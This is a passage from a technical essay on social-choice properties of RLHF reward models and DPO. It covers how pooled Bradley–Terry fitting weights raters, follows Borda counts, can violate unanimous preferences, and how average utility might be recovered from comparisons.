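A rater of strength 10 would have ten times the influence of a rater of strength 1 in a plain average of utilities, but has 1.9 times the influence in the pooled fit. Among raters with strengths well below 1, the weights are nearly equal, so the pooled reward is close to average utility.

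These weights can distort the result even when raters' disagreements cancel out. Aouad and colleagues give an example with two features, which we can call accuracy and humour. Half the raters value accuracy at 2 and humour at −1, and the other half value accuracy at 0 and humour at 1. The average values are 1 for accuracy and 0 for humour. But if both features vary equally across pairs, the first group's preferences have a strength of 2.24 and the second group's have a strength of 1. The first group then gets 41% of the total weight and the second gets 59%, so the pooled reward values humour at 0.23 times accuracy. The first group loses influence over humour because caring about accuracy makes its choices more predictable.

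The weights also depend on which pairs developers collect. If responses differ ten times as much in accuracy as in humour, the accuracy group's weight drops to 9%, and a unit of humour adds nearly five times as much to the fitted reward as a unit of accuracy. If responses differ a tenth as much in accuracy as in humour, the two groups have almost equal weights and the fit is close to average utility. The raters and their utilities are the same in all three cases. So the pooled reward passes the part of the weights test that compares responses but fails the part that compares sampling plans.

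### Intense raters are capped, not ignored

Aouad and colleagues go further and conclude from their formula that the fit ignores the people who care most, because w(v)v tends to zero as a rater's preferences become infinitely strong. This is incorrect under their own Gaussian assumption, because the preference strength v grows as fast as the weight w(v) shrinks.

For a rater of strength s, write n for the density of the standard normal distribution. Substituting t = sz gives

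s × w = s ∫ σ′(sz) n(z) dz = ∫ σ′(t) n(t/s) dt → n(0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399,

because n(t/s) approaches n(0) as s grows and σ′ integrates to 1. An infinitely intense rater pulls almost twice as hard as a rater of strength 1. The reason is that a rater of great strength wavers only on pairs she finds nearly equal, and doubling her strength halves the share of such pairs.

Aouad and colleagues also claim that the fit ignores intense raters in their 70/30 example, but this minority has a large, though limited, effect. Option 1 wins 51% of comparisons, and it would win 73% if the fit ignored the minority. In the lay summary of a later version, Aouad and colleagues write only that the standard method gives strong preferences too little influence and weak ones too much, which is correct when measured against average utility.

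If all raters are very consistent, each has a pull of about 0.4, so the pooled reward is a sum of their utilities after rescaling each rater's utilities to have the same standard deviation across the sampled pairs. This resembles Peitler and Schlag's menu-based rule, which uses the distance from worst to best instead of the standard deviation. Someone might choose this weighted sum on purpose. But this result relies on linear utilities and Gaussian features, and without those assumptions the pooled reward can violate the Pareto condition.

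### Scores that reverse a unanimous preference

A reward model with a freely adjustable score for every response can't reverse a unanimous preference between two single responses. If every rater prefers a to b, each picks a over any third response at least as often as she picks b over it. Response a then has the higher Borda count, as long as raters compare all pairs equally often.

This guarantee fails when the reward has to be linear in a few features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that a linear Bradley–Terry fit can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. Their proof uses six responses, in three pairs of near-copies. The table gives a numerical example of their construction, with a 60% majority and a 40% minority. The majority gives detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3, while the minority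 gives detail −1 and warmth 0. Raters compare every pair equally often and make no errors.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

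Everyone prefers c′ to c, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. But in the other 14 pairs, the majority picks the more detailed response. The fit therefore gives detail a weight of 0.22 and warmth a weight of 0.09, and scores c′ below c. It would rank this pair correctly only if warmth's weight were more than twice detail's.

Both groups' utilities favour c′, so no choice of non-negative weights, at least one of them positive, gives a weighted sum that ranks c above c′. The formula of Aouad and colleagues also concerns linear rewards, but the violation doesn't contradict it, because the feature differences between these six responses aren't Gaussian.

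Ge and colleagues' result applies to a wide class of training losses, including hinge loss, another common choice. They propose a different rule that keeps unanimous preferences as a constraint. They stress that their results are theoretical, and the example needs near-copies that differ in a specific way. The violation is also small, at 0.02 on scores that span about 0.55. The example refutes the claim that linear pooled rewards are always weighted sums, but it doesn't show that large violations are common.

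### A gamble that every rater rejects

Freely adjustable scores respect unanimous preferences between single responses but can violate unanimous preferences over lotteries, even when the raters are identical. Suppose every rater has a vNM utility of 0 for a harmful answer, 0.9 for a plain correct answer and 1 for an excellent answer. She always picks the better answer in comparisons.

The excellent answer wins both of its comparisons, the plain answer wins one and the harmful answer wins none. These totals don't reflect that the plain answer is nearly as good as the excellent one. With the usual regularisation, the three scores are evenly spaced. If the penalty λ is 0.1, they are about 1.76 for the excellent answer, 0 for the plain one and −1.76 for the harmful one.

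Now compare the plain answer for certain with a lottery that has a 60% chance of the excellent answer and a 40% chance of the harmful one:

| | Plain answer for certain | 60/40 lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater's expected utility | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected fitted score | 0 | 0.35 |

The pooled reward model ranks the lottery higher, contrary to every rater's preference. It makes this mistake whenever the chance of the excellent answer is above 50% but below 90%. Weights can't explain the mistake, because any positive weighted sum of identical utilities ranks lotteries as each rater does.

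A language model can face such a choice when an ambitious answer may turn out excellent 60% of the time and harmful the rest, while a plain answer is safe. If it can't produce the excellent answer reliably, training on these scores would push it to attempt the ambitious one anyway.

The example depends on raters who never err. If they chose with Bradley–Terry noise based on the same utilities, the fit would recover the scale of 0, 0.9 and 1, given enough data and a negligible penalty. Linear features can also help, as in the Gaussian setting of Aouad and colleagues, where identical raters yield a reward proportional to their common utility, however consistent they are. Comparisons between many nearly equal responses show how these raters trade one feature off against another, but the example has only three isolated responses and so lacks such comparisons.

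### In defence of the cap

The hidden weights show how much the cap protects against the extreme preferences that Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about. Suppose one group has a preference strength of 1,000 and wants the exact opposite of everyone else, whose strength is 1. If developers trained on average utility, the group would need only 0.1% of the raters to get its way. Under the pooled fit in the Gaussian setting, it would need 34%. Developers who worry that a few raters with extreme preferences could control the reward model have good reason to prefer the pooled fit.

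A cap also limits an error in how the Bradley–Terry model measures strength of preference. A rater's choices may be consistent because she cares a great deal or because she reads carefully. If two raters have the same values but one is ten times less noisy, the model assigns her utilities ten times as large, and adding them up would give her ten times the influence for being careful. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), which models raters' choices and response times together, avoids this problem by assuming that choice noise is the same for everyone. If that assumption is false, average utility is a less attractive standard, and departures from it are less clearly mistakes.

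But the cap applies to people with a lot at stake as well as to fanatics. It limits the influence of low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant just as it limits the influence of a group that wants the chatbot to preach its doctrine. Nobody decided how strict the cap should be, either. In the accuracy and humour example, the accuracy group's share of the weight ranged from 9% to almost 50%, depending on which pairs developers had collected.

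Protecting against fanatics also doesn't require giving up Harsanyi's sum. Developers could limit a rater's influence by multiplying all her utilities by the same small number. This changes her weight but not her ranking of lotteries, so the total is still a weighted sum. The fit to three isolated answers instead shrinks the large gap between the harmful and plain answers until it equals the small gap between the plain and excellent ones, which changes how the scores rank lotteries. Fear of fanatics can justify the small multiplier but not this shrinking, which went against a preference all the raters shared.

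## Does the Borda result hold for reward models as they are trained?

The Borda theorem assumes that raters compare every pair of responses equally often and that every response has its own adjustable score. Real reward models meet neither condition. Training then uses the scores to produce a policy, and that policy depends on more than the order of the scores.

### The choice of opponents

Let D(c) be the share of response c among the responses that developers draw for comparison, and suppose they draw the two responses in each pair independently. At the best fit, every response a then satisfies

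sum over c of D(c) × σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of D(c) × p(a, c),

where σ is the logistic function, r is the fitted score and p(a, c) is the share of comparisons that a wins against c. The right-hand side is a Borda count in which common opponents count for more than rare ones. The fitted scores follow this weighted count for the same reason that they follow the ordinary count under uniform sampling. So the theorem survives unequal sampling, but the ranking now depends on how developers collect the data.

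Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally common types of rater, who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response b has the highest average utility and narrowly beats a, which wins 49.8% of their comparisons. But a wins 57.5% of its comparisons with c, while b wins 52.0%. The order of a and b therefore depends on how often they are compared with c. If a and b make up equal shares of the sampled responses, b comes first when c's share is below about 3.7%, and a comes first when it is above that.

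More data would not help, as Shirali and colleagues stress, because the shares are part of the quantity that the fit estimates. The scores change very little here. Response b leads by 0.004 when c's share is 2%, and a leads by 0.0006 when c's share is 4%. When all three responses have equal shares, a leads by 0.067. A weighted sum of utilities could explain the reversal only if type A's weight rose from below 1.2 times type B's to above it just because developers sampled more of a response that neither type likes best.

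No choice of shares can reverse the order of two responses if one beats the other directly and does at least as well against every other response. If either condition fails, some choice of shares will reverse the order.

Shirali and colleagues tested how common vulnerable rankings are in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. They estimated utilities the same way as for the electric-vehicle question, then varied the shares of the answer options without removing any option. The Borda ranking could change on 306 questions (20%), and the top choice could change on 136 (9%). On half of the questions where the ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the total share between options was enough to change it.

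Shirali and colleagues call this a modest change, but on a question with four answers it can mean moving almost all of one answer's share to another. Most of the rankings could not change. The test also concerns survey answers, and nobody has shown that responses to a chatbot prompt behave similarly. A prompt has hundreds of possible responses instead of a few fixed answers, so there are more alternatives against which the results of two responses can differ.

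Near-copies of a response have the same effect as giving that response a larger share of the list of opponents. If a language model generates twenty wordings of the same refusal, refusals appear twenty times in the list. Procaccia and colleagues showed that developers can correct for this by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss.

If developers don't draw the two responses independently, the scores need not follow even the weighted count. In the earlier example, a beats b in 60% of comparisons, a beats c in 60%, and b beats c in 90%. When all pairs are equally common, b comes first. Suppose instead that raters never compare a with c, and compare the other two pairs equally often. Response b still wins a larger share of its comparisons than a does, 65% against 60%, but the fitted model scores a 0.41 higher than b. Response b's wins count for less because most of them came against c, a weak opponent.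 In this case the missing comparisons happen to restore the order of average utility.

### Features instead of a list

A typical reward model computes a response's score from its features, so two responses with the same features must get the same score. If the model can give any score to each group of responses with the same features, the proof of the Borda theorem still works for the groups. The model ranks the groups by the average Borda count of their members, with more common members counting for more.

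This can reverse a preference that every rater shares. Suppose a medical question has three answers: a detailed one with the correct dose, a detailed one with the wrong dose, and a vague one. Every rater ranks the correct detailed answer first, the vague one second, and the wrong detailed one last. If the features don't register the dose, both detailed answers get the same score. If wrong doses are twice as common as correct ones in the data, detailed answers win a third of their comparisons with vague ones. The model then scores the correct detailed answer below the vague one, which no weighted sum of the raters' utilities with non-negative weights could do.

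Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this kind of error from the errors that come from disagreement. They start with the excess loss, which is the model's average training loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows every pooled win rate. For a pair of responses, let p be the pooled win rate and q the average win rate over all pairs that look the same to the model. Then

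excess loss = average of KL(p, q) + average of KL(q, predicted win rate),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the information that the features discard. The second is the conflict among the remaining win rates that no single score can reproduce. The split is exact because the model has to make the same prediction for all pairs that look alike, so only their average win rate affects the second term.

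In their example, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. To match one of these win rates, the winner's score must exceed the loser's by log 2, or about 0.69. Matching all three would require the differences around the cycle to add up to 2.08, but with fixed scores they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

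Now suppose the responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third, while a model that uses both can distinguish all three. The table gives the excess loss per comparison of two different responses.

| Features used | Information lost | Conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
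| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The second feature reveals the cycle but doesn't make the predictions worse. The model still predicts 50%, but now because no score can express the differences rather than because it couldn't detect them.

Dong and colleagues tested the decomposition on simulated data and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). They turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise comparisons, took features from pretrained text encoders, and fitted one score to each group of items with the same features. As they added features, the information loss fell and the conflict rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They present these results as curves, without numerical values.

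Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse, but this doesn't follow if developers find the best fit on unlimited data. As long as the richer features keep every distinction the poorer ones made, every earlier score is still available, so the lowest possible total error can't rise. If a model does best with features of intermediate richness, there must be another cause, such as a fit that stops short of the best scores. With limited data, richer features can also lead a model to fit noise. The experiments do support the split into two kinds of error, although only MT-Bench concerns responses from AI systems.

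### Larger models and better data

Ge and colleagues showed that a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that a more flexible model doesn't always prevent this. They keep the raters' utilities linear but let the reward be a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on its parameters. In each case they construct a dataset on which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference.

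In the polynomial case, two thirds of the raters care only about one feature and the rest care only about another. The two groups disagree about every pair of responses except one, a pair of near-copies in which one response is slightly better on both features. Hollender and Kraiczy place the other responses so that only one polynomial of the permitted degree gives them their best scores. This polynomial falls as either feature rises, so it ranks the two near-copies in the wrong order. The loss from that mistake is too small to change the fit.

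For a polynomial of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. So each size of model fails on some dataset, but a larger model that can give each response in that dataset its own score would rank the near-copies correctly if raters compared all pairs equally often. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that larger networks of fixed size also fail, including the transformers that language models use.

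Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy return to linear rewards and treat each comparison as a direction, the difference between the features of its two responses. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all differences have the same length, and at least two raters want different things, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that raters never compared.

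This result matters for Harsanyi's theorem. By Farkas' lemma, a standard fact about linear inequalities, if all raters favour some direction, a linear reward respects all such shared preferences only if it is a weighted sum of the raters' linear utilities with non-negative weights. So in this ideal setting the pooled reward is a weighted sum. It still doesn't give every rater the weight she would have in average utility, because these raters never make errors and their choices don't show how strongly they feel.

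Developers could approach the ideal by rescaling the feature differences to equal length and giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions. Reweighting alone would not be enough, because Hollender and Kraiczy show that the guarantee fails if the directions are evenly distributed but the lengths vary. Real features may have thousands of dimensions, and it is unclear how much data would be needed to cover them evenly enough.

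### When majorities form a cycle

Pooled preferences can contain cycles, as in Dong and colleagues' example. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if no pair is tied, some scoring function agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. For three responses, they drew at random the share of raters holding each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

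They also prove that if at least three raters each draw a ranking at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. They prove this for two ways of drawing rankings. In the first, all rankings are equally likely. In the second, called the Luce model, each response has a positive weight, and a rater builds her ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight.

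Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences, but their model supports a weaker conclusion. Under the Luce model, a rater places a above b with probability λ(a)/(λ(a) + λ(b)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with utilities equal to log λ, so one reward function fits the whole population's win rates perfectly. Cycles in the majority preferences arise because a fixed panel of raters is a small sample, and when many responses have similar weight, the panel's majorities are close to random. A single cycle among thousands of responses also counts as a failure, however few pairs it affects.

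A sum of utilities gives each response one number, so it can't reproduce a majority cycle any more than a reward model can. A cycle is therefore not evidence against a weighted sum. If three equal groups hold the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, the majorities form a cycle. If everyone's utilities for their first, second and third choices are 2, 1 and 0, both the sum and the pooled reward model give a three-way tie. If the first group instead values a at 10, the sum puts a first, but a pooled model fitted to raters who never err still gives a tie, because their comparisons don't show how strongly the first group prefers a.

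The fit can disagree with the majorities even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example with groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, a majority preferred a to each of the other options, but the fit ranked b first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people's favourite colours.

All these examples assume that several raters judge each pair, but a preference dataset may have only one label per pair. According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF agrees with majorities if each comparison has a single label. For example, if the dataset has one label for every pair and the labels contain no cycle, the labels form a ranking. A response higher in the ranking has more wins, so the Borda order matches every label.

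But when a pair has only one label, the majority label is just one rater's choice. If 60% of raters prefer a to b, that label will favour b 40% of the time. A neural network also gives similar scores to similar responses, so it effectively averages labels across similar comparisons, possibly made by different raters.

### From scores to a policy

Even if the pooled reward ranks every response correctly, training on it can produce the wrong policy. Training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(β × score), so the resulting policy depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order.

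In the example from Shirali and colleagues, the fitted scores have the same order as average utility when c makes up 2% of the sampled responses. Suppose the starting policy produces responses in the same proportions as the dataset, and β is 10. The table sets c's value to zero in both score columns.

| Response | Average utility | Fitted score | Policy trained on average utility | Policy trained on fitted score |
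|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0.193 | 99.3% | 50.8% |
| a | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.7% | 48.9% |
| c | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% | 0.3% |

Average utility puts a halfway between c and b, but the fitted reward puts it 98% of the way from c to b. Changing β can't make the policies match, because it scales all the differences by the same factor. A test that only counts correctly ordered pairs would give this reward model a perfect score.

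The penalty for leaving the starting policy also makes training depart from Harsanyi's sum. Suppose every rater values a good answer at 1 and a bad one at 0, and the starting policy gives each a 50% chance. With the penalty's weight, β, at 1, the best policy under the training objective gives the good answer 73% of the time, although every rater would prefer 100%. The reward is exactly right in this example, but the objective as a whole violates the Pareto condition because the penalty depends on the starting policy, which isn't part of anyone's utility.

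The penalty makes sense because it keeps the policy near familiar responses, and a reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those it was fitted to. It is better understood as a precaution against errors in the reward than as part of the rule for combining raters. But because of the penalty, a response that the starting model rarely produced can remain rare even when raters would gain a lot from it.

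Training also changes which responses are available for later comparisons. Suppose developers start with equal shares of a, b and c, so that the fitted reward ranks a first. With β at 20, the new policy produces a about 79% of the time, b 21% and c 1%. If developers then collect comparisons of responses from this policy, c's share is below the 3.7% threshold, and the next reward model ranks b first even though the raters' preferences have not changed.

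Dong and colleagues used simulated data to study a similar loop that alternates between fitting a reward and shifting the responses towards higher scores. The total excess loss rose over ten rounds. They also prove that the loop settles only when all the responses it still produces have the same reward. These results concern repeated training, so they don't apply when developers collect one dataset and use it once.

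### Direct preference optimisation

DPO, which trains the language model on comparisons directly, uses the same loss as a pooled reward model. In place of a response's score it puts

(1/β) × log(new probability / starting probability).

If the language model can adjust each response's probability freely, the best fit must balance predicted and observed wins, as before. The ratio of each response's new probability to its starting probability therefore follows the weighted Borda order. The new probabilities may follow a different order, because a response with the highest ratio may have started out very rare. Shirali and colleagues point out that a related method, identity preference optimisation, uses the Borda count directly as its objective.

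DPO also has the problems caused by shared features. A language model builds a response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the implicit score is a sum over them. Changing a token's probability after one opening affects every response that begins that way. Dong and colleagues extend their decomposition to this case, with the same two kinds of error.

In theory, DPO and a pooled reward model fitted to the same data should rank responses identically. But in the Llama-3-8B experiment by Shirali and colleagues, DPO agreed with average utility on far fewer test pairs than the reward model did, so at least one of them must have been far from the ideal fit the theorem assumes. The Borda count is therefore a useful guide to the direction in which pooling pushes a trained model, but it can't reliably predict how the model will rank any particular pair.

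### Principles in place of raters

Some training methods now set the standard for comparing responses instead of leaving it to each rater. Hollender and Kraiczy describe how Anthropic first asked people to judge responses by stated principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then developed Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the comparisons. They suggest treating each principle as a voter.

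When principles replace raters, the mathematics of pooling stays the same, but the fitted reward could at best be a weighted sum of principles. Harsanyi's theorem would support treating that sum as utilitarian only if the principles represented people's utilities. Unanimity also becomes a more practical test. Thousands of raters will seldom all prefer the same response in a pair, but three principles will often favor the same one, which makes it easier to detect a reward that ranks the pair the other way.

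None of this work measures how much current commercial models are still trained on pooled human comparisons. The Borda result applies to such a model only to the extent that its developer fits a reward, or a policy through DPO, to comparisons from many people without modelling how those people differ.

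## Can average utility be recovered from raters' comparisons?

Pooled training usually doesn't compute average utility, and in general no method can recover it from the same comparisons if each label comes from an anonymous rater who judges a single pair. To recover it, developers need either an assumption about how raters disagree or more data about each rater.

### Two populations with the same data

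In the earlier example, 70% of raters prefer option 1 to option 0 by 1 unit of utility, and 30% prefer option 0 by 10 units. In a second population, by comparison, everyone prefers option 1 by 0.047 units.

| | Divided population | United population |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random rater picks option 1 | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Average utility of option 1, with option 0 at zero | −2.3 | +0.047 |

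Each label comes from a new rater, so in both datasets every label has an independent 51.2% chance of favoring option 1. A method that receives only the labels can't tell which population produced them. Its ranking is wrong for the divided population if it puts option 1 first, and for the united population if it puts option 0 first. Collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the 51.2%, which is the same for both populations.

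Changing the raters' weights doesn't avoid the problem. If the minority has any positive weight, strong enough opposition from it makes the weighted sum negative, while option 1 still wins 51.2% of the comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons can't always recover average utility, even when raters make no errors. In one population, half the raters prefer option b to option a by 3 units and the other half prefer a by 1, so b leads by 1 on average. In another, half prefer b by 1 and half prefer a by 3, so a leads by 1 on average. The labels split evenly in both populations, so they can't be used to tell which option has the higher average utility.

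Shirali and colleagues prove a more general result, which covers any model in which the chance of picking an option changes continuously with the difference in utility. They let the amount of data a method needs depend on the average utilities, but not on how raters disagree. Under that condition, no method can rank options by average utility even slightly more reliably than random guessing.

One proof that average utility can't be recovered from comparisons starts by supposing that every rater prefers option 1 by 1 unit. If instead 99% of raters are indifferent and the other 1% prefer option 1 by 100 units, the average is still 1, but option 1 wins only 50.5% of comparisons. Making more raters indifferent and the others' preferences proportionally stronger brings the data as close as we like to fair coin tosses. This works for any original ranking, so a successful method would have to recover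 every possible ranking from practically the same data.

Developers could instead try to limit how badly training can turn out. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that Gölz and colleagues (2025) found that pooled training can do very badly in the worst case and that a rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, has the best worst-case guarantee.

These proofs depend on how strong preferences can be. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that utilities have known limits. Its method of proof gives the following figures for two options and Bradley–Terry raters.

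| Strongest preference any rater can have | Largest average lead that a majority of labels can reverse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 3.2 |

For example, if 45% of raters prefer option 1 by 10 units and 55% prefer option 0 by 2.4, option 1 leads by 3.2 units on average but wins only 49.6% of comparisons. A lead above the limit in the table always produces a majority for the better option. So single comparisons are nearly enough to identify the better option when preferences are weak compared with choice noise, but they can be badly misleading when some raters almost always choose the same option.

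### Symmetric disagreement

Developers can recover the ranking of options by average utility if raters disagree symmetrically. Disagreement is symmetric if, for every type of rater whose utilities differ from the average, an equally common type differs by the same amounts in the opposite direction on every option. Aouad and colleagues show that the majority then prefers the option with the higher average utility in each pair.

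Let t be option a's lead over option b in average utility, and let D be the amount by which one rater's own difference in utility departs from t. The share of comparisons that a wins is

g(t) = E[σ(t + D)].

If t is zero, a rater with departure D picks a with probability σ(D), and the matching rater with departure −D picks it with probability σ(−D). These probabilities add up to 1, so each pair averages ½ and g(0) = ½. Since g rises with t, option a wins more than half of its comparisons with b exactly when its average lead is positive.

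The pooled fit can get even such a case wrong. In the earlier example, half the raters valued option a at −0.8 and half at 3.2. The disagreement is symmetric and a beats both b and c, but the pooled reward model ranks b first.

Aouad and colleagues propose a different loss, which they call the sign estimator. Minimizing it selects the scoring function that predicts the most labels correctly, regardless of how far apart the scores are. On any pair, predicting the majority's choice gets the most labels right. Average utility does this on every pair, so no scoring function can predict more labels correctly. In the example, the sign estimator ranks a first.

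If each response's score can be adjusted freely, the sign estimator recovers only the order of the responses, because the number of correct predictions doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Harsanyi's sum also depends on those sizes, which determine how it ranks lotteries. Linear utilities solve this problem if the comparisons include small differences in every direction, because the order then reveals how much raters on average value each feature relative to the others. This gives average utility up to a positive multiplier, which developers can absorb into β when they train the policy.

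The method needs more data than ordinary fitting. Aouad and colleagues prove that its error shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of labels, so under this guarantee halving the error can take eight times as many labels. Finding the best scores is also computationally hard, because a small change in a score usually leaves the number of correct predictions the same. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace that number with a smooth approximation, which they gradually sharpen during training.

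For general utilities, the proof requires more symmetry than Aouad and colleagues state. They assume that raters' utilities for each option, taken separately, are spread evenly around that option's average. But the proof needs the difference between two options to be symmetric, and it may not be:

| Share of raters | Utility of option 1 | Utility of option 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | −2 | 0 | −2 |
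| One third | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| One third | 4 | −3 | 7 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Option 1 has the higher average utility but wins only 41% of comparisons, even though each option's utilities are evenly spread. The linear version avoids this mismatch because it assumes symmetry for a rater's whole list of tastes at once.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on their 200 simulated people without making the disagreement symmetric. The angle between the fitted tastes and the true average tastes was 63° for pooled training and 41° for the sign estimator, and the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from about 12% to 8%. The advantage grew when they exaggerated the disagreement. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used raters' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups and fitted a reward model to each.

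An angle of 41° is still large. If responses differed equally in all directions, it would put 23% of pairs in the wrong order (41/180). The actual figure is 8%, which suggests that much of the remaining error concerns features on which these responses rarely differ. The same error could misorder more pairs in another set of responses.

The symmetry assumption excludes the cases where pooling looks most unfair. Disagreement in the Pell Grant example is lopsided, and the sign estimator would rank the majority's preferred option first. With only two options, the estimator always gives the same ranking as the pooled reward model, including in the 70/30 example.

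### Two labels from the same rater

Suppose each rater compares options 1 and 0 twice, with independent errors. In the united population, a rater picks option 1 both times with probability 26.2%, which is 51.2% squared. In the divided population, the probability is 37.4%, because the minority almost never picks option 1 and the majority picks it often. Two labels per rater are therefore enough to distinguish these populations.

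Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to correct DPO. Let z be a rater's probability of picking the first option. The chance that she picks it twice is E[z²], and the chance that she picks it once and then switches is E[z(1 − z)]. These add up to E[z], so the labels give the variance of z across raters:

Var(z) = E[z²] − (E[z])².

If d is a rater's difference in utility and d̄ is its average, dividing Var(z) by σ′(d̄)² gives an estimate of Var(d), which the Taylor expansion of win rates described earlier requires. The corrected method chooses the policy so that the whole expansion, rather than σ(d̄) alone, matches the win rates. Anonymous single labels aren't enough to make this correction. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator, a broad class that covers most practical learning methods, can reliably estimate Var(d) from them.

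Raters don't have to see the same pair twice. Shirali and colleagues use any two labels from the same person to fit a model that predicts the joint probability of both outcomes. They then apply the model to the case where both comparisons involve the same pair. This works only if the model generalises well from different pairs to identical ones.

The correction works well for moderate disagreement. If half the raters prefer one option to another by 0.5 and half by 1.5, an uncorrected fit to that pair gives a lead of 0.94, while the corrected one gives 1.00, the true average. But in the 70/30 example, the corrected equation has three solutions, about −1.95, +0.09 and +1.87. The first is close to the true average of −2.3, but the equation alone provides no way to tell which solution is right. The expansion uses only the variance of raters' preferences, and it becomes inaccurate when some preferences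 are strong.

Shirali and colleagues also ran a simulation with three types of rater whose favourite responses lay at different points on a circle. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise near the middle type's favourite, although average utility was higher near the other two types' favourites. With the correction, DPO favoured those higher-utility responses instead. Making the correction stronger than the theory prescribes brought the policy even closer to the best one, so developers would probably have to tune its strength in practice.

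### Panels that agree

If one rater of every type labels each pair, the pairs on which they all agree reveal the sum of their utilities. Let dᵢ be type i's difference in utility between options a and b. The chance that all of them pick a is the product of the σ(dᵢ), and the chance that all pick b is the product of the σ(−dᵢ). Since σ(d)/σ(−d) = exp(d), dividing the first product by the second gives

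odds of a, given agreement = exp(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

Among unanimous panels, option a therefore wins with probability σ(d₁ + … + dₙ). This is a Bradley–Terry model whose utility is the sum of the types' utilities. Shirali and colleagues fit it directly with a version of DPO that multiplies the policy's implicit score differences by the number of types, so the scores match average utility.

In the summary example, this changes the ranking. The three types prefer medium summaries to long ones by −3, 1 and 1 units, which sum to −1. Medium wins 50.3% of pooled comparisons, but long wins 73.1% of the unanimous ones, which equals σ(1). However, the three types agree on only 9.4% of panels, and the method discards the rest. A panel of ten raters in the 70/30 proportions would agree about once in 10,000 times.

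The panel also has to contain every type of rater. If developers draw several raters at random for each pair, each label is an independent draw with the same pooled win rate, so how often panels are unanimous depends only on that rate.

Shirali and colleagues prove that any direct loss must discard disagreements to find the right policy from unlimited data, even though discarding them looks wasteful. They define a direct loss as one that trains the policy in a single step and depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the old and new policies give them.

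The case of two types shows why. Suppose their leads for a are θ + s and θ − s, which average to θ. When the two types agree, the odds that they both chose a are exp(2θ), whatever s is. But the ratio of disagreements to agreements is cosh(s)/cosh(θ), which grows without limit as the gap between their leads widens. If disagreements affected the fit at all, their effect would depend on s, so the fit couldn't be right for every population with the same average. Shirali and colleagues state the theorem for more than three types, but this argument needs only two.

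Disagreements still show how each type of rater chooses. Developers can use every label by fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results, but they then have to train and store more models.

Shirali and colleagues tested the agreement-only loss on the HH-RLHF dataset, using Llama-3-8B and the same three artificial rater types as before. The table shows how often the results agreed with average utility on the test pairs.

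| | Pooled labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The new loss removed about two fifths of the reward model's errors but only an eighth of the policy's, so most of the policy's errors probably have causes other than pooling.

The test also avoided the method's main drawback, which is having to discard pairs whose three labels disagree. Shirali and colleagues redrew the labels for each pair until they agreed. With real raters, this would mean asking the same three people repeatedly until random errors made them agree, which could take a very long time on a divisive question.

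### Repeating a comparison

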